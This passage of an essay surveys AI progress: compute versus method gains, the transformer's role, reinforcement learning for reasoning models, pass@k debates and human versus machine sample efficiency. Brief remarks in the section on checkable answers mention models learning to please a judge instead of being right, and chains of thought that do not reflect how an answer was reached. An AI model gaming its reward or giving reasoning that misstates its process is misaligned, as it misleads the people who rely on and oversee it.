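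The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny networks across several orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach's team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the first two rows still accounted for most of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A harder problem is that researchers spent years learning to scale transformers well but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

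Ho reports that training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude over the decade, and Gundlach attributes another 3.5 to better methods. As a rough estimate on that logarithmic scale, compute supplied about two-thirds of the progress, the move to transformers about a quarter, and other methods about a tenth.

But progress can't be cleanly divided between methods and compute, because the gains from each depended on the other. At the smallest scale that Gundlach's team compared, all the changes in method together improved efficiency by only a factor of 7.9, so most of the transformer's gain appeared because compute grew. The same growth in compute would have improved performance much less with LSTMs.

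### Progress since the transformer

Patel and Han started from GPT-2's 2019 recipe, which already used a transformer, so their experiments show the gains from refinement without the gain from adopting the transformer. By 2025, changes to the model and its training had given a 3.7-fold gain, much less than the 12-fold gain from better data. This fits Gundlach's finding that the later refinements were modest.

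However, Patel and Han think compute savings are the wrong way to value much of this work. As models grow, weight updates can become unstable and chips can run out of memory. Many improvements make larger training runs possible by preventing these failures. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure this benefit, because no amount of extra compute helps a method that breaks down at the larger size.

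Small refinements look more valuable in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, or about 4% per step on average. But the contest measures minutes rather than operations, so part of the speedup may come from code that uses the chips better. It also doesn't show which changes would still help a model thousands of times larger.

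Estimates based on finished models are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI put models and tests on a single scale, even when the models had not taken the same tests, and compared capability with training compute. Their estimate of the rate of progress in methods was higher than those in earlier work, but broadly consistent with them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated far faster catch-up progress, which is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. For each level, MIRI fitted a line over time through the models that reached it with the least training compute. Averaging the lines one way gives a 60-fold fall in the compute needed each year, and averaging them another way gives a 16-fold fall.

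| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of published models | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Small models' scores on simple tests, including gains from data | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, including later training | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

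The MIRI figure is the least reliable. Its results for single capability levels ranged from barely above 1 to more than 19,000 a year, which suggests that a few unusual models can strongly affect the result. It also measures catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The figure includes the benefit of reasoning models as well.

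Even a reliable rate of progress would depend on which older method it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. The 63% growth comes from using one old invention at larger scale, not from a steady flow of new ones.

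### Whether the transformer was a new paradigm

The argument that the transformer was a new paradigm relies on Dosi's idea that a new paradigm removes a limit everyone had been working around. The transformer removed two. First, information no longer had to pass through a memory of fixed size. Second, a transformer can process every token of a training passage together, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations at once than an LSTM, which must finish one token before it starts the next. The compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it leaves out this second advantage and probably understates how much the change helped in practice.

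The transformer also passes the trend test, because its loss falls more steeply than the LSTM's. Its lead was modest at first and large later, as with the first jet cars.

The transformer still learns by the same principle as the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Both predict the next token and improve through many small corrections to their weights. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already added attention to a recurrent network for translation in 2014, and the transformer's designers kept the attention and removed the recurrence. Gundlach and colleagues also tested only the kind of LSTM in use before the transformer, leaving out later variants such as xLSTM, so they have shown that a historical design fell behind but not that every recurrent network must.

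The transformer seems best described as a new architecture within the same learning paradigm. That is awkward for the strictest form of the scaling view, since the recipe its proponents want to scale owes much of its efficiency to a change of design. It doesn't help the replacement view much either, because researchers made the change without giving up the core of the paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend on finding fundamentally new architectures rather than refining existing ones. One large transition is weak evidence for a general pattern, but their data give little reason to expect refinements alone to match that transition.

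### What lowered OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI attributes the sharp fall in its models' loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, which leaves open how much came from better methods and how much from more compute. It says automated research played a smaller part, but that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

Cotra and Denain call the acceleration very striking and discuss what further data would help to interpret it. gw thinks they should also have considered whether OpenAI was simply catching up, and cites Greg Brockman's description of Spud, an OpenAI model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That would have left time to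 scale up further with unused compute. On this account, better methods and more compute both contributed, and humans did most of the work on the methods.

The evidence that AI sped up the research is stronger for Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation there, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted some key findings, and the study measured capabilities at a different company, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's loss. The Decoder reports that in METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best AI models found improvements of only 1 to 1.5%, though they started from code that people had already optimised heavily.

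Even if OpenAI published the training compute of each base model, outsiders might not be able to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because the lowest achievable loss on its test code, called the floor, is unknown. Suppose the old method followed Hoffmann's curve, on which 100 times more compute halves the reducible loss (the loss above the floor), and the total loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.5, the reducible loss fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and the old method would have needed about 18 times more compute to achieve this. If the floor is 0.7, the reducible loss fell from 0.20 to 0.06, and the old method would have needed about 3,000 times more. If compute actually increased 18-fold, that would explain all of the improvement in the first case, but in the second, better methods would account for the remaining factor of about 170.

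A controlled comparison would avoid much of this uncertainty. OpenAI could train small models at several sizes with its 2023 and 2026 recipes, using the same training data so that extra code doesn't affect the result, and measure the compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss on the same code. If the ratio of old to new compute stayed constant across sizes, OpenAI would have found a one-time efficiency gain. If the ratio grew with size, the new recipe would have changed how much models improve with further compute, as the transformer did.

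## Step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Further training and longer outputs let it far outscore GPT-4o without a better base model. This was probably the largest change in how language models are built since the transformer, but it is hard to classify as a new kind of system or a scaled-up version of the old one because the network's design stayed the same.

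### How developers train a reasoning model

Researchers had known since about 2021 that language models do better at arithmetic and logic when they write out intermediate steps. At first they asked for the steps or showed the model worked examples. With o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce steps that lead to right answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each answer against the known solution or by running the model's code on tests. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely.

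A common version of the update subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 98% chance of failing all 16.

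Reinforcement learning makes any habit that leads to right answers more common, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on competition mathematics for *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. After training, the model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3, and its average response had doubled to about 6,500 tokens.

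This training used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

A trained reasoning model can also use more compute on each question, since every extra token takes another pass through the network. This extra compute may have mattered more than the training itself. The philosopher Toby Ord separates the two effects in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). In his example, reinforcement learning gave a modest boost when the chain of thought stayed the same length. Chains about 30 times as long gave a much larger boost, though the model could use them productively only after the training.

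### What a transformer can't work out in one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row and hold the letters A to E. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4. A model that writes down each arrangement gets:

| Swap | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |

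Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so a list of a thousand swaps takes a thousand easy steps. A model that answers at once has to combine the whole list in a single pass through its layers, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the list.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what this limit implies in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. Tracking swaps among five or more objects lies outside TC⁰ if a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true. In that case no such transformer can do it for lists of every length, however good its weights are. A chain of thought removes the limit to a degree that depends on its length:

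| Length of the chain for an input of *n* tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to *n* | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the swaps |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
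| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a map. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Transformers with a chain of thought of unlimited length can simulate any computer program.

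The limit is less severe than the swap example suggests. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, so a network with dozens of layers could in principle handle any list people are likely to give it. But researchers know of no similar shortcut for some other problems in P, such as working out what follows from a long list of rules like "if A and B, then C". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) studies such problems. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes it, a chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise require proportionally more layers.

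Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. They add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The result is therefore best read as an explanation of why writing out steps helps, not as a guarantee that a reasoning model can solve every problem in P.

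It does count against the simplest version of the scaling view in one respect. Training a model of fixed depth on more data can't take it past this limit, but letting it write out intermediate steps and read them back can. Yet this is a change in how the network is used, and GPT-3's design already allowed it, because every language model reads its own output each time it adds a token.

Models may not need text to get the extra steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly without turning them into words. Earlier work it cites found that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Solving these problems seems to depend on the number of sequential steps rather than on language.

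### Why reasoning doesn't lower the loss

In the post that published its losses, OpenAI says one weakness of using loss to measure a model's intelligence is that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without reducing the loss. This follows from how developers measure loss.

Suppose a text lists 20 swaps and then immediately names the letter in the first cup. A base model that hasn't learned to combine the swaps in one pass gives each of the five letters a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.61 on that token. If the same model writes out each arrangement and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it reaches the right answer about 98% of the time. Its weights haven't changed, so its loss on that token in the original text is still 1.61. The loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, without letting it write out intermediate steps first.

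Pretraining still affects how long a chain of thought can be and remain reliable. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model would finish a thousand swaps correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 90% at 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the error per step tenfold allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to long tasks. This may be why chains of thought became useful only once base models were fairly good. These figures are too low for models that notice and correct their own mistakes, which reinforcement learning encourages.

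### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

If reinforcement learning only draws out what a model gained in pretraining, as OpenAI holds, then pretraining limits what the model can do. Reinforcement learning may instead give the model new abilities, as it did for programs that learned Go by playing against themselves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of solving it at least once. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256.

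Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 50%.

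Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at small *k*, but their base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 declined.

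A model given many attempts could get some answers right by guessing. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 primary-school problems that the base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

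*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The trained model solved 29 primary-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

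Yue and colleagues found that a model could solve more problems after training on chains of thought written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. The distilled model beat the base model at every *k* they tested. They don't rule out that reinforcement learning could do the same, and they suggest that more training or more interaction with an environment might change the result.

### Longer training and new strategies

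Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued for longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported that it found solutions its base model could not. This is the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues, whose models were mostly trained for less time on narrower sets of problems.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared a later version of the ProRL model and 19 other models with the models they started from. It split each gain into three parts: finishing more often before the token limit, getting a larger share of finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, which the paper calls reach, never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For the ProRL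 model on physics, at the token limit used in its training, the whole gain came from finishing more often.

Treating a problem as beyond a model after only eight failures makes it easier to credit training with new abilities, so the small effect is strong evidence that training added few to these models. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% held up when he resampled or read the answers. But all the main comparisons started from models that already reasoned at length, often because their developers had distilled a stronger model into them, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add. The study is also a preprint by one researcher, and 18 of the 20 trained models have no more than 7 billion weights.

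Other experiments found larger gains on some tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics and tested it on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics tests, however, they saw the same fall at large *k* as Yue and colleagues.

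Cheng and colleagues argue that the same process can raise or lower coverage. A model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning changes how often it picks each strategy. If the base model succeeds with the right strategy once in 5,000 attempts on average, it has an 18.5% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). Training that makes success ten times as common raises that chance to 87%, even though the base model already had the strategy. If training on other problems makes the strategy rarer, coverage falls. A higher pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability.

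They also compared the strategies the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, against 3.24 for the base model), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the base model had not used on that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it searches. The base model did use binary search on other problems. A strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so some of the strategies that seemed new were probably just rare in the base model.

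Zhang and colleagues tried to find which parts of a model's answers account for the gain from training. They had the base model answer 120 AIME problems but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it.

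The base model can evidently carry out most of the reasoning once something steers it at the right points. The steering isn't trivial, though, since Zhang and colleagues recovered much less of the gain when they used the base model's own most probable token at the same kind of point. Similarly, a good mathematician uses mostly the same algebra as a weaker one, but a large part of the skill is knowing which step to try next.

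*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a stronger case that training can create abilities by combining simpler skills. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training on easier tasks raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but sampling from it would almost never have produced the whole solution, so I would call this a new ability for practical purposes.

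A model still learns nothing from problems it almost never solves, so Cai and colleagues supplemented reinforcement learning with solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained it on the stronger model's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the new strategies came from the stronger model, the results can't show how the strongest model in the world would get past its own limit.

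*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. That seems right for the small open models that researchers can test. The answer could be different for leading companies' models, which are much larger and trained for longer. Outsiders can't test this because the companies don't let them sample the base models thousands of times.

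### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how performance grows with reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share at the start and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a model that starts at 0.21 with a ceiling of 0.61 reaches 0.41 at M, 0.53 at twice M and 0.606 at ten times M, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

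Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run that lasted 100,000 chip-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. Cheng and colleagues later found that such forecasts were less reliable for some mixtures of training problems and some kinds of test.

Success rates often leveled off far below 100%, but developers could raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer chains of thought also raised it. A larger model surpassed the final performance of a model with 8 billion weights using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the method and the set of problems, and better pretraining can raise it.

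Ord's estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning requires is more discouraging. He read the slopes off OpenAI's charts for o1, which show AIME scores against compute. Using 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more answering compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, gives the same improvement as 1,000 times more answering compute. By Ord's rule, getting that improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

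Reinforcement learning teaches a model little for the compute it uses, partly because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. Attempts also tend to get longer during reinforcement learning, so each one takes more compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training while it was a small part of that total. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remaining.

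Ord's slopes come mainly from one competition and one company, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. A later chart for o3 fits his slopes, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Khatri's results suggest that Ord's estimate is too pessimistic for a developer who also improves the base model, because a better base model needs less reinforcement learning to reach the same score. Ord also wrote that the industry may have lost the ability to turn more compute into intelligence. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is evidence against that, though it doesn't refute his estimate for reinforcement learning.

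*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, uses Ord's figures to argue that AGI is very unlikely by 2032. It says another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would be physically impossible and would bring a gain users might not notice. The first claim follows from Ord's arithmetic, but the second contradicts Ord, who equates that increase with a whole GPT generation. The argument also applies only to a company that scales reinforcement learning alone.

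### The need for answers that can be checked

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models partly because a program can check mathematics and code cheaply. Earlier chatbots relied on people's preferences between answers, which cost more to collect, and a model can learn to please the judge instead of being right. Programs can't check history or advice in the same way, which limits this training as it limits the use of synthetic text. The results of a business plan may also take years to arrive.

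Training on checkable problems can improve a model's performance on other tasks. Most of the models that Yang tested had seen little or no physics during reinforcement learning. In the 16 cases where the starting model usually finished within the token limit, the trained model was also right more often on physics. Cheng and colleagues found less consistent results. When they trained two different models on the same mathematics problems, one model's score rose and the other's fell on many other tasks.

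Even in mathematics, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such rewards aren't enough to ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or has any effect on it. A model can be right for reasons that its chain of thought doesn't show. This matters more when people can judge an answer only by its reasoning than when the solution is already known.

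### What kind of change it was

Reasoning models fit the extension view best. Developers kept the transformer and the method of small corrections, then added a training stage and had the models write out intermediate steps. Zhang's substitutions suggest that the models' performance still depends mostly on the older components. By Dosi's standard, the change also has one mark of a new paradigm, because it removed a limit on sequential steps that developers had previously addressed by adding layers.

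Supporters of the scaling view can reply that reinforcement learning and chains of thought are now among the methods they want to scale. That is a fair claim about the future, but anyone who said in 2022 that only scaling remained to be done left out a change that later produced much of the progress. Even with these methods, a released model's weights stay fixed, so it can solve a hard problem one day and have to start again the next unless someone saved its notes.

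## Learning from few examples and learning after release

A person learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model trains on, and keeps learning for life. A released model stops learning until its developer trains it again. The first gap is in sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. The second is in continual learning, which means learning new things while keeping earlier skills. Critics of the scaling view often treat both gaps as differences in kind.

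### Human and machine data compared

Four comparisons come up repeatedly:

| Activity | Person | Machine | Machine's total divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning language | 200 million words by adulthood | 36 trillion tokens | 180,000 |
| Taking in raw data | 100 terabytes of vision by age four | 60 terabytes of text | 0.6 |
| Practising driving | 900 miles | 200 million miles | 220,000 |
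| Practising StarCraft II | 23 years | 13,300 to 60,000 years | 580 to 2,600 |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 210 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. The open model Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Patel thinks frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The comparison is partly unfair because models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages from those tokens, and no one person learns all of that. Children also learn from much more than words.

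Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes of data through the eyes, while a large language model trains on about 60 terabytes of text. He gets the first figure from two million optic nerve fibres each carrying one byte a second for 16,000 waking hours, which comes to 115 terabytes, and the second from 30 trillion tokens at two bytes each. In 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre, which gives 1,150 terabytes. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this rate was too high, citing measurements of guinea-pig eyes that suggest about ten bits a second. At that rate, and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a four-year-old would have taken in about 86 terabytes, close to LeCun's lower estimate.

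By this count, children learn from at least as much data as language models. But there is probably less to learn from a byte of vision than from a byte of text, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, while a writer has picked out what seemed worth saying. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, adds in the comments on the post that people born blind miss nearly all of this data, yet are just as capable as everyone else except at tasks that need sight. Patel makes a similar but weaker point about deaf people who sign and read. It is weaker because sign languages are full languages, and a child with signing parents sees plenty of one. Byrnes's point seems to rule out the volume of visual data as the explanation for human intelligence. Touch, hearing and the freedom to act on the world could still matter a great deal.

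A learner driver who practises for 30 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's have driven about 10 billion with a person supervising. Mileage is a poor measure of how much data a system needed to learn, because Waymo's cars could already drive when they covered most of that distance. But Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, which are not in the table.

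AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play, and then practised against versions of itself. The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts this practice at 60,000 years. The LessWrong post uses training rates in DeepMind's paper to estimate 13,300 years across 12 training setups running side by side, or about 1,100 years each. Each setup practised about 48 times as long as a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is a deliberate overestimate of human practice.

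### What a teenager brings to the first driving lesson

The usual reply is that people don't start from nothing. By age 16, a teenager has spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people tend to do. The LessWrong post describes learning to drive as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles would take 6.7 million hours. Counting the teenager's earlier experience therefore cuts the ratio of Waymo's hours to the teenager's from 220,000 to about 70. For Tesla, the ratio falls from 11 million to about 3,600.

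Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this kind of earlier learning helps people in a simple platform game. Players normally finished the game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that, for example, a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. Similar changes to a smaller game mostly didn't affect a reinforcement learning program, which had started with no knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

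Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving system's whole record, so his argument gives both learners the same experience. He imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours at the wheel with little instruction. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

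This is the best version of the sample-efficiency argument, because pointing to the teenager's earlier experience doesn't answer it. The LessWrong post replies that a large part of the problem is that the driving models are too small. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that experiment, and Byrnes doesn't think size or cost is the obstacle.

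Evolution may have given people another head start. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. Its 3 billion base pairs, at two bits each, carry at most 750 megabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. But evolution could have supplied things that need little space, such as a wiring plan, a learning rule, or rewards like curiosity and pain. If these features of the brain's design explain why people learn so efficiently, they support the view that current AI lacks something in its design.

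Byrnes and the forum post both say that something fundamental is missing, but they draw opposite conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics chip, which would let AGI arrive abruptly. The forum post predicts that AGI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap.

### Whether a larger model would need less data

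On the scaling view, people learn from fewer examples than models do because the brain is a much bigger network. Larger models do learn more from each token, and Patel estimates that the brain has roughly 20 times as many synapses as a frontier model has weights. But Hoffmann's scaling law implies a limit to how much size can help.

When a developer splits compute optimally between weights and data, the size term in that formula is about 0.82 times the data term. Making the model infinitely large would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its value without raising the loss. The data term is inversely proportional to D^0.28, so the developer could reach the same loss with about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Epoch AI's corrected constants give a factor of about 7. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since no increase in model size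 would cut the data needed by even a factor of ten.

That goes further than the formula supports. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that mostly saw each token once, so it doesn't describe a huge network trained for a long time on the same small body of text. Gwern suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* that brains learn somewhat like this, as heavily oversized networks that make very large changes to their connections. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training, memorise little and then settle on solutions that generalise well, much as in grokking. This is a hypothesis, but it shows how the brain's efficiency could come from an unusual way of training a neural network rather than an entirely different kind of learner.

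### Progress with less data

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, participants train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. The organisers reported that the first year's winners scored higher on tests of grammar and basic language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the 180,000-fold gap therefore seems to reflect how much models learn about the world rather than how much text they need to learn a language. The 2024 contest also let participants train on images with text, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models, so if sight helps children learn language, current methods haven't reproduced that benefit.

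Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens, roughly Patel's estimate for a person, with unlimited compute. Training on the same text many times eventually led models to memorise it. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual, then combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the full method could match standard training on 5.2 times as much data.

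Other researchers add artificial data. The LessWrong post describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of wordless moving patterns generated by simple hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. The model had presumably learned from the patterns how to work out a rule from context. Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set. On question-answering tests, this gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought.

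These gains are useful but far too small to close the gap between a frontier model and a person. Most of them also come from using more compute to learn from less data, which developers have had little reason to do while text was plentiful.

The largest reductions in the experience needed to learn a task have come in games. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns a model of how a game behaves, uses the model to plan, and trains repeatedly on past experience. On a standard set of 26 Atari games, it had 100,000 moves to learn each game, or just under two hours of play. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester, but it beat the human on only 15 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored about 100 points and the human scored about 70,000.

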